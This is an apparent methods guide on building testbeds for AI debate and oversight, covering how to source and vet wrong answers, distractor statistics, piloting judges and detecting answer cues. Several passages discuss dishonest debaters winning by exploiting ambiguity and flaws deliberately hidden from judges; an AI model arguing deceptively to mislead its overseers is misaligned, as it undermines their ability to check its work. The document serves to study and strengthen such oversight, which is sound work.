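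The easiest way to make a wrong answer defensible is to make it partly right, but then it is no longer clearly wrong. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on TruthfulQA, a test of popular falsehoods, in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. In six of them, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by interpreting it in a way that supported the assigned answer. The judge may not have made a mistake in those six debates.

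The pattern differed on the logic task PrOntoQA, where Kenton and colleagues had built each wrong answer by replacing statements in a correct chain of reasoning with their negations, such as "is not" for "is". They traced 11 of the 12 errors they examined to the judge's faulty logic. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw, but the judge had not made use of it. Because these answers are indisputably wrong, such failures are much better evidence about the judge.

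Khan and colleagues deal with the conflict by screening for questions that are hard for timed readers but clear to untimed ones. The same approach works for disadvantages besides limited time. A distractor should look plausible to the unaided judge, and informed judges should reject it almost unanimously.

A builder can check for concessions before the main experiment by having the debater model argue for each candidate distractor several times. This screening should test only whether the model makes a serious case. Keeping the distractors that a lone consultant argues for most successfully would lower the accuracy of consultancy by design and could make debate look better by comparison.

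### Mistakes that models make themselves

Someone supervising an AI system is more likely to face a wrong answer that the system produced while trying to do the task, such as a program that fails on an unusual input, than one invented to catch them, like a distractor in an exam. Testbeds can use the system's mistakes directly. For their mathematics task, Kenton and colleagues had Gemini Pro 1.0 write 32 short programs for each word problem. The two options were a program that gave the recorded answer and one that gave a different answer. Elasky and colleagues went further and had their judges assess whatever solution the proposing model produced.

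A mistake that a model has made should be easier to defend than an arbitrary wrong option, because it seemed plausible to at least one model. But these mistakes go out of date as models improve. Collecting them also tends to bring in questions with wrong answer keys, since an answer that differs from the key may be right.

The five datasets in *FindTheFlaws* cover most of the ways to obtain a flawed solution. In each, the wrong answer comes with reasoning.

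| Dataset | Where the flaws come from | How people checked them |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA (medicine) | GPT-4's own answers, about 80% of them wrong according to the key | Two clinicians reviewed each answer |
| CELS (law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban) | Arguments by two models for opposite answers | Two or three experts reviewed every sentence |
| Modified TheoremQA (mathematics and science) | GPT-4 inserted errors into correct solutions | The researchers reviewed and revised them |
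| GPQA Diamond Plus (science) | GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions | Experts revised 165 drafts and accepted 33 |
| Python650 (programming) | GPT-4 inserted bugs into programs | Test cases, then two programmers |

Inserting an error lets the builder control where it is, but does not guarantee a wrong answer. In four cases, a corrupted TheoremQA solution still reached the correct result by coincidence. For Python650, Recchia and colleagues kept only programs that failed the original test cases, then selected bugs that GPT-4 had missed when asked to look for them. The bugs are therefore hard for GPT-4, but not necessarily for another judge.

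Checking a model's natural errors takes more work, and even specialists often disagree about where an argument goes wrong. In Adversarial MedQA, the clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. Neither clinician agreed with the answer key on 97 of the 319 questions, and Recchia and colleagues marked those questions as unreliable. In the surgery part of CELS, two experts read the same arguments sentence by sentence. Both considered 598 of the 2,383 sentences flawed, but they disagreed about another 479.

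Labels for individual errors are still worth having. With two options, a judge can reject the wrong answer for a bad reason and get full credit. A builder who knows what the error is can check whether the judge found it, and whether the honest debater pointed to it or won with some other argument.

A later version, *FindTheFlaws* (2026), shows that models that are similarly good at spotting bad solutions can differ in how well they explain what is wrong with them. Recchia and colleagues gave both tasks to eight models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. On GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error. The hardest task used arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best model's explanation matched the expert's in 40% of these cases, compared with 26% for the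 human baseline. The low human figure could mean that the errors are hard to find or that programmers describe them differently.

Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that inserted flaws may differ from those of a model trying to deceive. Natural errors may differ too, because an honest model makes them without trying to get them past a judge. Natural errors are probably the better choice for a testbed about everyday supervision. A test of whether debate can expose deception needs flaws that someone has tried to hide, such as those in the experts' revised solutions to GPQA questions.

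### Distractors written by language models

Writing good distractors usually takes an expert's time, but language models can produce them in seconds. *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (Alhazmi, Sheng and Zhang, 2026) gave models a few similar questions as examples and had them write a rationale with each distractor. Prompting with examples substantially outperformed recent distractor-writing systems on six benchmarks. The rationale is also useful for a testbed because it begins an argument for the wrong answer.

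It is less certain whether people fall for such distractors. In studies published in 2025 and 2026, several medical schools put model-written and teacher-written questions in the same exams. Most of these studies report on nonfunctioning distractors, usually defined as those chosen by fewer than 5% of students. In *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*, 47% of the model's distractors were nonfunctioning, compared with 35% of the teachers'. With 25 questions from each source, that difference is borderline statistically significant.

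Model-written distractors did worse in two other exams. *Human Expertise Outperforms Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education Assessments* found that 17 of 25 model-written questions had at most one working distractor, compared with 9 of 25 expert-written ones. In the endodontics exam of *A Psychometric Comparison of Faculty-Authored and Large Language Model-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, 14 model-written questions had only one working distractor out of three, which left students with something close to a two-option question. Some others had no working distractors and so offered no real choice.

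More human input or better training may narrow the gap. In *Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine*, the AI-assisted questions more often had three or four nonfunctioning distractors (57% against 43%), but the difference was not significant. *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology* used a model trained further on material from the field and found no significant difference from teachers' questions in difficulty or discrimination. However, neither the model's questions nor the teachers' reliably separated stronger from weaker students, so the teachers' questions were a low standard for comparison.

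The result can reverse when models take the test. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a benchmark of nonverbal social reasoning, included questions with one distractor written by an expert and two written by a Qwen model. When the models under test made a mistake, they chose the expert's distractor 22% of the time and each of the generated ones about 39% of the time on average. If the errors had been spread evenly, each distractor would have received 33%. This comparison is cleaner than the exams in one respect, because both kinds of distractor appear in the same question. But it does not establish that every generated option is wrong, and an arguably correct option would also attract choices that are scored as errors.

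The subjects and the distractor-writing models differ between these studies, so the studies can't prove that models and people fall for different distractors, though that explanation is plausible. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) had five models write distractors for science questions. The models' distractors overlapped more with one another than with those written by people. If models share ideas about what sounds plausible, a model may be more likely than a student to fall for another model's distractors. A builder who plans to use human judges should pilot the distractors on people.

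The choice of model used to write the distractors also matters. On one set of general science questions, where guessing is right 25% of the time, Zotos and colleagues tried always picking the option most prevalent in Wikipedia, without reading the question. This was right 34% of the time with human-written distractors and 39% with distractors from the largest Qwen model, but only about 20% with those from Gemma and GPT-OSS.

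Asking another model to rate the distractors is a poor substitute for a pilot. In *SciCustom* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 rated the distractors in 500 generated questions an average of 7.9 out of 10 for plausibility. Without the supporting scientific context, it answered 22% of the questions correctly, close to random guessing. This low accuracy is good evidence that superficial clues did not give the answers away, but it doesn't show that any particular distractor is tempting, because a model that guesses evenly among the options would get about the same percentage right.

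Models may also be a better source of wrong answers for debate testbeds than the exam studies suggest. An exam question needs several working distractors, while a two-option debate item needs only one. In the pediatrics exam, the model's questions had an average of 2.1 working distractors out of four. A builder could have a model write ten candidates for each question and keep the one that tempts the most pilot judges.

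The most tempting candidate may be tempting because it is correct. Suppose one candidate in 50 is a defensible answer, and judges always prefer such a candidate to the truly wrong ones. With ten candidates per question, about 18% of the finished items would have two defensible options. Checking a random sample of candidates would suggest a problem rate of only 2%, so an expert has to check the selected distractor for every item.

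## Testing whether each wrong answer works

A distractor that is certainly wrong can still fail if judges never choose it, or if better judges choose it more often than weaker ones. Exam makers look for these failures with distractor analysis, which uses answers from a pilot to check each option separately. They call a distractor functioning if enough test-takers choose it and weaker test-takers choose it more often than stronger ones. A spreadsheet is enough for the basic analysis if the pilot recorded which option each judge picked, not just whether the answer was right.

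### One item, step by step

The procedure below draws on methods from *A Practical Comparison of Selected Methods of Evaluating Multiple-Choice Options* (Malec and Krzemińska-Adamek, 2020), which tried them out on English-language test questions.

1. Score every judge on the other items in the pilot, leaving out the item under test so that it can't influence its own result.
2. Sort the judges by this score and divide them into a weak, a middle and a strong group.
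3. Count how many judges in each group chose each option.
4. Flag any distractor that fewer than 5% of all judges chose.
5. Calculate the correlation between choosing an option and the judges' scores. It should be positive for the key and negative for a distractor.
6. Plot each option's share against the ability groups. The resulting line, called an option curve or trace line, should rise for the key and fall for a distractor.

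In the invented example below, 300 judges answered an item with four candidate distractors. To keep the arithmetic simple, everyone in the weak group scored 16 out of 40 on the other items, everyone in the middle group 22, and everyone in the strong group 28.

| Option | Weak 100 | Middle 100 | Strong 100 | Share of all | Correlation with score | Correlation, against the key only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
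| Key | 26 | 36 | 46 | 36% | +0.17 | |
| A | 45 | 28 | 12 | 28% | −0.30 | −0.35 |
| B | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12% | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| C | 13 | 22 | 30 | 22% | +0.17 | +0.05 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2% | −0.12 | −0.24 |

The first correlation compares the judges who chose an option with the whole group:

(average score of the option's choosers − average score of all judges) / standard deviation of all scores × √(p / (1 − p))

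Here p is the share of judges who chose the option. The 85 judges who chose A scored 19.7 on average, compared with 22 for all judges, and the standard deviation is 4.9. The correlation is therefore (19.7 − 22) / 4.9 × √(0.283 / 0.717), or about −0.30.

*How Much g Is in the Distractor?* (Forthmann, Förster and colleagues, 2020) points out that this comparison can mislead on hard items. Suppose 10% of judges choose the key and score 30 on average, 20% choose an almost-right distractor and score 24, and the other 70% score 20. The overall average is about 22, so choosing the almost-right distractor correlates positively with score, even though the judges who chose it scored 6 points lower on average than those who chose the key. The second correlation avoids this problem by including only the judges who chose that distractor or the key.

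The four distractors in the table need different treatment.

- **A** works. Nearly half of the weak judges chose it, and few of the strong ones did. The builder should keep it.
- **B** is popular enough to pass the 5% rule, but judges of every level chose it equally often. They may be guessing or misreading it. It needs rewriting, or can go.
- **C** appeals more to strong judges than to weak ones. The +0.05 is too small to show that C's choosers are better than the key's, but it should have been clearly negative. An expert has to compare C with the key before the builder uses the item.
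- **D** attracted six people out of 300. They were mostly weak, so D does no harm, but removing it would change almost nothing.

C may have drawn the strong judges because the answer key is wrong or because both options are defensible. Or C may be definitely wrong, but tempting only to judges who know something about the subject. In that case it may be the most valuable distractor of the four, since a supervisor of capable AI systems will also face mistakes that fool knowledgeable people. We can't tell from the numbers which explanation is right. Malec and Krzemińska-Adamek give a more extreme example, in which 70% of low scorers but only 20% of high scorers chose the supposed key, while one distractor drew 30% of low scorers and 80% of high scorers. The most likely explanation there is that someone recorded the wrong key.

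Fixed cut-offs are convenient for large pools, but they don't replace looking at the table. Malec and Krzemińska-Adamek required that at least 10% of low scorers choose each distractor and that less than a third of high scorers do. C passes both tests. Their strictest check, a chi-square test of whether an option's curve is flat, can reject a distractor that works. It rejected one whose choosers fell steadily from 26 in the lowest of five groups to 14 in the highest. Malec and Krzemińska-Adamek dropped this test, which was the only one that 248 of the 910 questions failed.

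### What these checks find in real exams

Many wrong answers, or distractors, in real exams don't work. *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions* (Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed, 2009) analyzed 514 four-option questions from seven nursing exams in Hong Kong. It counted a distractor as functioning if at least 5% of students chose it and it drew more students from the bottom 27% than from the top 27%. Of the 1,542 distractors, only 52.2% met both criteria, and 10.2% were chosen by nobody. All three distractors worked in 13.8% of the questions, and none did in 12.3%. *Examination of the Quality of Multiple-choice Items on Classroom Tests*, a study of 1,198 questions, found a similar proportion of failures, 45% of 3,819 distractors.

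The correlation step, or a comparison of strong and weak students, is worth doing. In the nursing exams, 1,001 distractors passed the 5% rule, but 196 of them, about one in five, attracted at least as many strong students as weak ones. Some of these 196 probably did so by chance, because most of the exams had about 74 students, with only 20 in each comparison group.

Professional exam writers do not seem to do much better. *Rarely selected distractors in high stakes medical multiple-choice examinations* (Rogausch, Hofer and Krebs, 2010) looked at 737 five-option items from the Swiss federal medical exams, each taken by more than 600 candidates. Only 2.8% of the items had four distractors that each attracted at least 5% of candidates. *An investigation into the optimal number of distractors in single-best answer exams* (Kilgour and Tayyaba, 2015) found that 7.1% of 480 items at Cardiff University's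 medical school met the same standard.

Experts are needed to judge whether an option is wrong, but they can't replace a pilot because they are unreliable at predicting whether anyone will choose it. Rogausch and colleagues asked 37 experienced clinicians to mark the least plausible option in a set of these questions, with the correct answers shown. On items where one or two of the four distractors had attracted under 1% of candidates, an average of 52% of the clinicians marked one of those distractors. Random marking would have done so 25% to 50% of the time. A majority vote of the clinicians did better, marking such a distractor on 64% of the items.

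Questions with more working distractors also tend to be better at separating strong from weak test-takers, but how easy the questions are may explain part of this link. In *Evaluating single-best-answer questions in dental materials education*, Vij, Herbert and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between the number of distractors that passed the 5% rule and a question's discrimination, across 691 questions in an online question bank. Easy questions score low on both measures, because when nearly everyone is right, there are few wrong answers to spread across the distractors and strong students can't do much better than weak ones. After Vij and colleagues adjusted for easiness and other features of the questions, the number of working distractors no longer had a significant effect on discrimination (p = 0.078), though a more even spread of wrong answers across the distractors still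 did (p = 0.013).

Their data also show the risk of small pilots. The typical question had 33 respondents. When Vij and colleagues randomly split these respondents in half and calculated discrimination in each half, the two sets of results correlated at only 0.15. The 5% rule is also unreliable at this size. With 33 judges, a distractor passes if at least two choose it, so one that would attract 10% of judges in the long run would fail in about one pilot out of seven. Tarrant and colleagues note that option curves typically need at least 200 test-takers.

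### Why easy questions fail the 5% rule

If 96% of judges choose the key, the distractors share the remaining 4%, so none can reach 5% and all fail the rule, however well written they are. If 90% choose the key, at most two distractors can pass, and both pass only if each draws exactly 5%.

The usual correction makes the threshold depend on how easy the item is:

threshold = 0.1 − (0.1 × proportion correct)

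This means each distractor must attract a tenth of the judges who got the item wrong. The threshold is 1% on an item that 90% of judges answer correctly, rises to the old 5% when half are right, and is higher still on harder items. For the invented item above, where 36% chose the key, a distractor would need 6.4%.

*A comparison of 3- and 4-option multiple-choice items* (Chen, Harman and colleagues, 2023) applied both rules to two anesthesiology exams. The fixed rule flagged 41.8% of the distractors in one exam and 53.6% in the other as too unpopular. The adjusted rule flagged 22.4% and 29.3%, so nearly half of the apparent failures were due to easy questions. *Examining distractor qualities of pediatrics subject tests from a national assessment* (Pan and Jiang, 2022), which analyzed a Chinese pediatrics test with 44,332 examinees, shows that the adjustment can lower or raise the number of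 flagged distractors. On an item that 72% answered correctly, the adjusted rule cleared both distractors that the fixed rule had flagged. On an item that 36% answered correctly, it flagged two instead of one.

Rogausch and colleagues argue for a fixed threshold of 1% in licensing exams, because usually no more than 5% of candidates fail. They also found that candidates who chose a rare distractor were further below average than those who chose a popular one, so a distractor that few people choose can still identify the weakest candidates.

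The adjusted rule matters for a licensing exam, which is meant to catch a few unprepared candidates. It is less useful to a testbed builder, because an item that 90% of unaided judges answer correctly doesn't put them at a disadvantage. The item is still too easy for those judges even if its distractors pass the adjusted rule. Passing does give the builder a reason to keep the distractors, since weaker judges might fall for them.

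Both rules are lenient on the hard items that a testbed needs. Suppose 40% of judges choose the key and 6% choose one distractor, just enough to pass either rule. If the builder keeps only those two options and judges choose between them in the same ratio, 87% (40 out of 46) will be right. A distractor this weak can serve as one of several on an exam, but it would make a two-option debate item too easy.

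### A model with a curve for every option

Dividing judges into groups is a crude way to draw an option curve. In 1972 R. Darrell Bock proposed a statistical model, the nominal response model, that estimates a smooth curve for every option from the same answers. It gives the probability that a judge of ability θ chooses option k:

P(k) = exp(a_k θ + c_k) / [sum of exp(a_j θ + c_j) over all options j]

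Ability is on a scale where 0 is average. Each option has an intercept, c, and a slope, a. The intercept is how attractive the option is to an average judge. The slope is how its attractiveness changes, relative to the other options, as ability rises. The key should have the highest slope. Only differences between options matter, so by convention an item's slopes add up to zero, and so do its intercepts.

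The distractors' slopes show which mistakes are worse. *Same Test, Better Scores* explains the idea with puzzles in which three rules determine the next figure in a series. One wrong figure may follow two of the rules while another follows none, so a person who picks the first has probably understood more than a person who picks the second. In the invented item below, the half-right option has a slope between those of the key and the crude mistake.

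| Option | a | c | Chosen at θ = −2 | Chosen at θ = 0 | Chosen at θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 1 | 0 | 2% | 31% | 81% |
| Half-right distractor | 0 | 0.5 | 26% | 51% | 18% |
| Crude distractor | −1 | −0.5 | 72% | 19% | 1% |

As judges' ability rises, the share choosing the half-right option first grows and then shrinks. If the pilot only included judges with abilities between −2 and 0, the option's curve would only rise, like option C's in the earlier example. A builder who tests non-experts should expect to see this sometimes, which is another reason to ask an expert before rejecting a distractor that better judges choose more often than weaker ones. The ratio of key-choosers to distractor-choosers is a safer guide than the distractor's curve alone. This ratio rises steadily with ability for the half-right option, but for option C it fell from 2.0 among weak judges (26 to 13)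 to about 1.5 among strong ones (46 to 30).

The model also predicts what will happen if the builder removes options, because it assumes that, for judges of equal ability, the ratio between the probabilities of choosing any two remaining options stays the same. It predicts that an average judge would be right 38% of the time against the half-right distractor alone and 62% against the crude one alone. The crude distractor also separates strong judges from weak ones more sharply, because its slope is further from the key's. Like the simpler predictions from four-option shares, these predictions fail if two options make nearly the same claim.

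The model's drawback is that it needs many judges. Forthmann and colleagues consider 200 people too few for a closely related model, and suggest simpler statistics for selecting items in small pilots. With enough data, fitting the model is routine. *Improving olfactory assessment*, for instance, used the mirt software package to check the distractors in a smell-identification test.

### How much a language model's wrong answer reveals

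Language models are easier to recruit than people, and they can produce a probability for every option instead of a single choice. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fits an extended version of Bock's model to these probabilities, using 189 language models and 31,554 items from 14 benchmarks. In one item, the correct answer is the Sun, and Saturn is a distractor that attracts models with partial knowledge. Scoring the item only as right or wrong would not distinguish Saturn from the other wrong answers.

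Scoring answers only as right or wrong loses information about a test-taker's ability. Fei and colleagues measured this loss with Fisher information, a statistic for how precisely an answer lets us estimate that ability. Knowing which wrong option a model favored increased the information from an average item by 101%. At that rate, 50 items scored by option would measure ability about as precisely as 100 items scored right or wrong. The information increased on all 14 benchmarks.

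The benefit is greatest when there are few items. With the full set, right-or-wrong scoring ranked new models almost exactly as the complete data did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Ranking models by their wrong answers alone, with no record of how many questions they got right, gave a correlation of 0.94. But Fei and colleagues also largely preserved the full ranking using 41 informative items chosen for each model (a correlation of 0.85 on a stricter measure). Testbeds are closer to this case, since debates are expensive and the experiments often use one or two hundred questions.

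Bock's original model isn't enough to extract this information, however. Fei and colleagues compared each method's ranking of 48 models with the models' scores on a public leaderboard of human preferences. Plain accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the leaderboard, Bock's model at best 0.83, and the extended version 0.92. The extended version allows for three tendencies that have little to do with ability: some models spread their probabilities more evenly than others, some choose certain answer positions more often, and models differ in what they guess when a question is too hard. A builder who fits the original model to language-model judges risks mistaking these tendencies for properties of the distractors.

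The 101% is also an average over models ranging from 70 million parameters to the large systems of 2026. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning, and the items had almost six options on average. A testbed's judges will usually be more alike than these models. When an item has only one distractor, all wrong answers are the same, so the extra information is zero.

### Who should take the pilot

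Whether a distractor works depends on who is judging, so the pilot has to use the same kind of judge as the experiment. Models are a poor substitute for people here. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, compared language models with students on 3,202 four-option questions. When a model was wrong, it picked the students' most common wrong answer about half the time, compared with a third by chance. The probabilities that models assigned to the distractors correlated at 0.28 to 0.37 with how often students chose them.

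Asking a model to play a weaker student can help a builder estimate how hard a question is. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models simulate classrooms of pupils answering 631 mathematics questions. The share of simulated pupils who answered correctly correlated at up to 0.82 with the share of real pupils who did. Models that were relatively weak at mathematics predicted better. But these results only concern how many pupils were right, and two equally hard questions can have their wrong answers spread quite differently among the distractors.

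Distractor analysis also depends on how weak and strong judges differ, and models are poor at predicting that. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 42 models to estimate how well each of 793 reading questions separated weaker from stronger students. Among questions at the same level of English, the estimates had a median correlation of 0.01 with real students' results. Calculating each question's separation from the models' own answers raised the correlation to only 0.23. Models told to answer as low, medium or high scorers did not reliably answer like those students.

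When the experiment's judges are models, it is hard to find judges who differ enough. Running a single model many times doesn't produce a weak group and a strong group. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that the answers of simulated test-takers cluster in a narrow band even when their prompts differ. A builder should instead use several models, some weaker and some stronger than the intended judge, and give them the same information that the judge will have.

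If a testbed hides the text and nobody in the pilot has read it, a judge's score on the other items may mostly reflect luck or skill at guessing, so sorting judges by score is of little use. The builder can instead compare judges who have read the text with judges who haven't. A good distractor attracts many of the judges who haven't read the text and almost none of those who have. If those who have read it also prefer the distractor, the builder needs to check the answer key.

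### Analyze first, then cut

Most debate experiments use two options, so the builder will eventually discard all but one distractor. The analysis is only useful before then, because a single distractor's share of responses is whatever the key doesn't get, and its correlation with ability is the key's with the sign reversed. Two-option results may show that an item is bad, but not that another distractor would have been better.

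The table at the beginning of this section shows why this matters. The predictions below assume that judges in each group keep choosing between the key and the remaining distractor in the same ratio as before.

| Distractor kept | Weak judges right | Middle judges right | Strong judges right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37% | 56% | 79% | 57% |
| B | 68% | 75% | 79% | 74% |
| C | 67% | 62% | 61% | 63% |
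| D | 87% | 95% | 100% | 94% |

With A, the item separates weak judges from strong ones very well, but with C, weak judges do slightly better than strong ones. A protocol that made judges more knowledgeable could therefore make their answers look worse with C. A builder who looked only at average accuracy might consider A and C interchangeable, because it is similar for both.

Removing options that don't work is fairly safe. Chen, Harman and colleagues report that an exam board removed the least effective distractor from every question in two 150-item exams. The average score rose from 65.7% to 67.7% in one and stayed the same in the other, though different physicians took the exams each year. Cutting more options can remove distractors that do work. Rogausch and colleagues simulated a cut from four distractors to two. If everyone whose chosen distractor was removed switched to the correct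 answer, the average score on the internal medicine questions rose from 78.9% to 82.8%, and reliability, a measure of how consistently an exam ranks its candidates, fell from 0.74 to 0.62. If they switched at random instead, the changes were much smaller.

New judges should then answer the final two-option items, because a distractor that performed best out of several probably did so partly by luck.

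## Finding cues that give the answer away

An answer cue is any feature of the options or presentation that reveals the key without the knowledge the item is meant to test. For example, the key may be the longest option, or the only one that fits the grammar of the question. Even when a distractor tempts many judges in a pilot, other judges can use such cues to spot the key without knowing anything about the subject.

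How a cue distorts an oversight result depends on who can see it. Suppose unaided judges get 50 of 100 two-option items right, and judges who have read a debate get 75. Now suppose we add a cue to 20 of the items that leads everyone who sees it to the correct answer.

| | Unaided judge | After a debate | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| Cue in the options | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
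| Cue in the debate transcript | 50% | 80% | 30 points |

A cue in the options helps the unaided judge most, so it shrinks the measured benefit of debate, while a cue in the transcript helps only the judges who read it, so it inflates that benefit. In this example, reporting the share of the gap between unaided and informed judges that debate recovers corrects for a cue in the options but not for one in the transcript. If informed judges get 95% of the cue-free items right, debate recovers 56% of the gap with no cue, 56% with a cue in the options, and 67% with a cue in the transcript.

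Most tests for cues hide part of the item or apply a simple rule such as "choose the longest option", then compare the score with chance, which is 50% for two options and 25% for four. On 200 two-option items, a score of about 57% or higher is unlikely to be luck.

### The options without the question

If judges beat chance when they see only the options, something in the options is helping them. Song and Park (2026) ran this test in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, using three small open models on 1,000 items from each of four benchmarks. They replaced every word of the question with a mask and kept four options per item, so chance was 25%.

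| Benchmark | Question shown | Question masked |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| ARC (school science) | 91.4% | 40.5% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 60.2% | 32.5% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 83.4% | 26.7% |

CommonsenseQA comes close to passing. HellaSwag fails badly, since the models kept most of their accuracy without the question.

Stronger models can answer more questions correctly from the options alone. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, October 2025) tested 12 models on ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level SuperGPQA. All 12 beat chance without the question, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC. Step-by-step reasoning improved options-only accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 25 of 36 when the models could see the question.

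To find out how models chose answers without seeing the question, Balepur and colleagues read 180 reasoning traces on ARC items. Some of the reasoning was shallow, as when a model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, eliminated false statements, noticed what several options had in common, or guessed the missing question and answered it. These guesses matched the real question 83% of the time when the model chose the right option, but only 9% of the time when it chose the wrong one. Shallow cues were also more common when the model chose the wrong option.

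The team concludes that a high options-only score does not by itself show that an item is flawed, because the model may have used the knowledge the item was meant to test. This conclusion depends on the traces reflecting how the models chose their answers. To check this, the team altered the options of 42 items, for instance by duplicating the correct answer, and the models always either mentioned the change or switched answers. The team still treats the traces as tentative evidence, and could not rule out that the models remembered some items from training.

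The argument is convincing for a benchmark of knowledge or reasoning, but in an oversight testbed, a judge who can infer the answer from the options doesn't need help, even if the inference is legitimate. The difference between a shallow cue and a legitimate inference matters mostly for deciding how to fix the item. The builder should rewrite the options if judges rely on a shallow cue, but if they make a legitimate inference, the item may be well written and just too easy for those judges.

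One ARC item asked whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine without seeing the question, because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model picked the glass bottle.

### Telling shortcuts from inference

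*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turned this distinction into an automatic test. Three models see only the answer options, pick an answer and guess the question. If the majority answer is correct but the guessed question doesn't match the real one, BenchMarker records a shortcut. GPT-5 compares the two questions, and it agreed with human annotators on 82% of a validation set.

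On TruthfulQA, the models answered 83% of items correctly without the question, but BenchMarker counted only 6% as shortcuts, which is probably too low. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version with the question hidden. A decision tree can't reconstruct a question, so the options must contain strong cues. A model that recognizes the question may not need those cues, but a different judge could still use them.

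TruthfulQA's makers responded with a two-option version, and according to *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, they selected the wrong answers by hand and matched them to the correct ones in format and length where possible. Some cues remained. *Judging by the Cover* describes an audit that tests whether surface features can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The audit's score fell close to chance only after 314 of the 790 pairs were removed, ending at 0.528 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing pairs in an order fixed in advance never got the score below 0.583. The method that reached 0.528 refitted the audit after each step, which presumably helped because new cues became useful as others disappeared.

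Questions that pass the test with one model may fail it with another, as the title of *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) suggests. The study found no options-only advantage on LEXam, a set of law exam questions, and attributes this to how the options are written rather than to the subject. A builder should run the test with several models, including the intended judge, and with people if people will be judging.

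### The question without the source text

When a testbed hides a text, the next test is to show judges the question and options but not the text. Unaided judges see the same material, so a score above chance leaves less room for help to improve accuracy. If judges score just as well with the options alone, the cues are in the options. If adding the question raises the score, judges are probably using background knowledge or rejecting options that don't fit the question.

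QuALITY does not fully pass a check for cues that give the answer away, because the best model scored 43.3% without the article. When Pang and colleagues gave the same model relevant excerpts, it scored only 55.4%, so looking at that score alone would lead a researcher to overestimate how much the model got from reading.

Khan and colleagues used only QuALITY's science-fiction stories, so that real-world knowledge would help little. Their unaided model judge scored 48%, about what guessing would give. Unaided people scored 60%, which suggests a modest cue, but 24 questions are too few to establish one.

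The fix is to use unfamiliar source texts and write distractors that are plausible to someone who hasn't read them. Discarding every item that an unaided judge answered correctly is a poor substitute, because some of the remaining items will be there only because the judge made an unlucky guess, and new judges would still have to provide the baseline.

### Answer position

If the key comes first in 70% of two-option items, a judge who always picks the first option scores 70%. The builder can prevent this by putting the key first in a randomly chosen half of the items.

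A judge can still favor one position after the positions are balanced. The legal benchmark study *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* found that models avoided the first option even when Cyrillic letters or digits replaced the usual labels, so they were avoiding the position rather than the letter A. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without assistant training, always chose A. Such a judge scores 50% when positions are balanced, whatever help it gets. A builder should therefore report both each judge's accuracy and how often it picks the first option.

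### Option length

Item writers can easily make the correct answer longer than the wrong ones by adding qualifications until nobody can dispute it. To check for this, the builder counts how often the longest option is correct, which should be half the time with two options. If the figure is higher, an unaided judge may do well just by choosing the longest option.

Across a set of items, unequal option lengths are a cue only if the key tends to be the longer option or tends to be the shorter one. In the BenchMarker audit, Balepur and colleagues found options of noticeably unequal length in 52% of HellaSwag items and 43% of items in GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version. The builder can rewrite the options to similar lengths, or make the key the longer option in half the items and the shorter one in the other half.

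### Word overlap with the source

The correct answer may also repeat the source's wording while the distractors paraphrase it or introduce new words. Pang and colleagues tested QuALITY for this cue by calculating what fraction of each option's words appeared in the article. Always choosing the option with the highest fraction was right 26.6% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance, so QuALITY passes this test.

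Debaters quote the source, so if the correct answer shares more words with the source than the distractors do, a judge could pick it by matching words without following the argument. An unaided judge who can't see the source can't use this cue. The overlap would therefore tend to inflate the measured benefit of debate, or of any help that includes quotations. The fix is to paraphrase the correct answer and put some of the source's words into the distractors.

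QuALITY also shows that a dataset can pass one test for giveaway cues and still contain others. Word overlap is almost no help in picking the right answer, yet a model that wasn't given the article still beat chance by 18 points.

### Recall of a published benchmark

A model judge may have seen a published item, or the text it depends on, during training. To test for this, the builder can search for each item online and compare the judge's accuracy on the items found with its accuracy on the rest, because there is no chance level to compare against. If the two sets are equally hard and the judge remembers nothing, its accuracy should be about the same on both.

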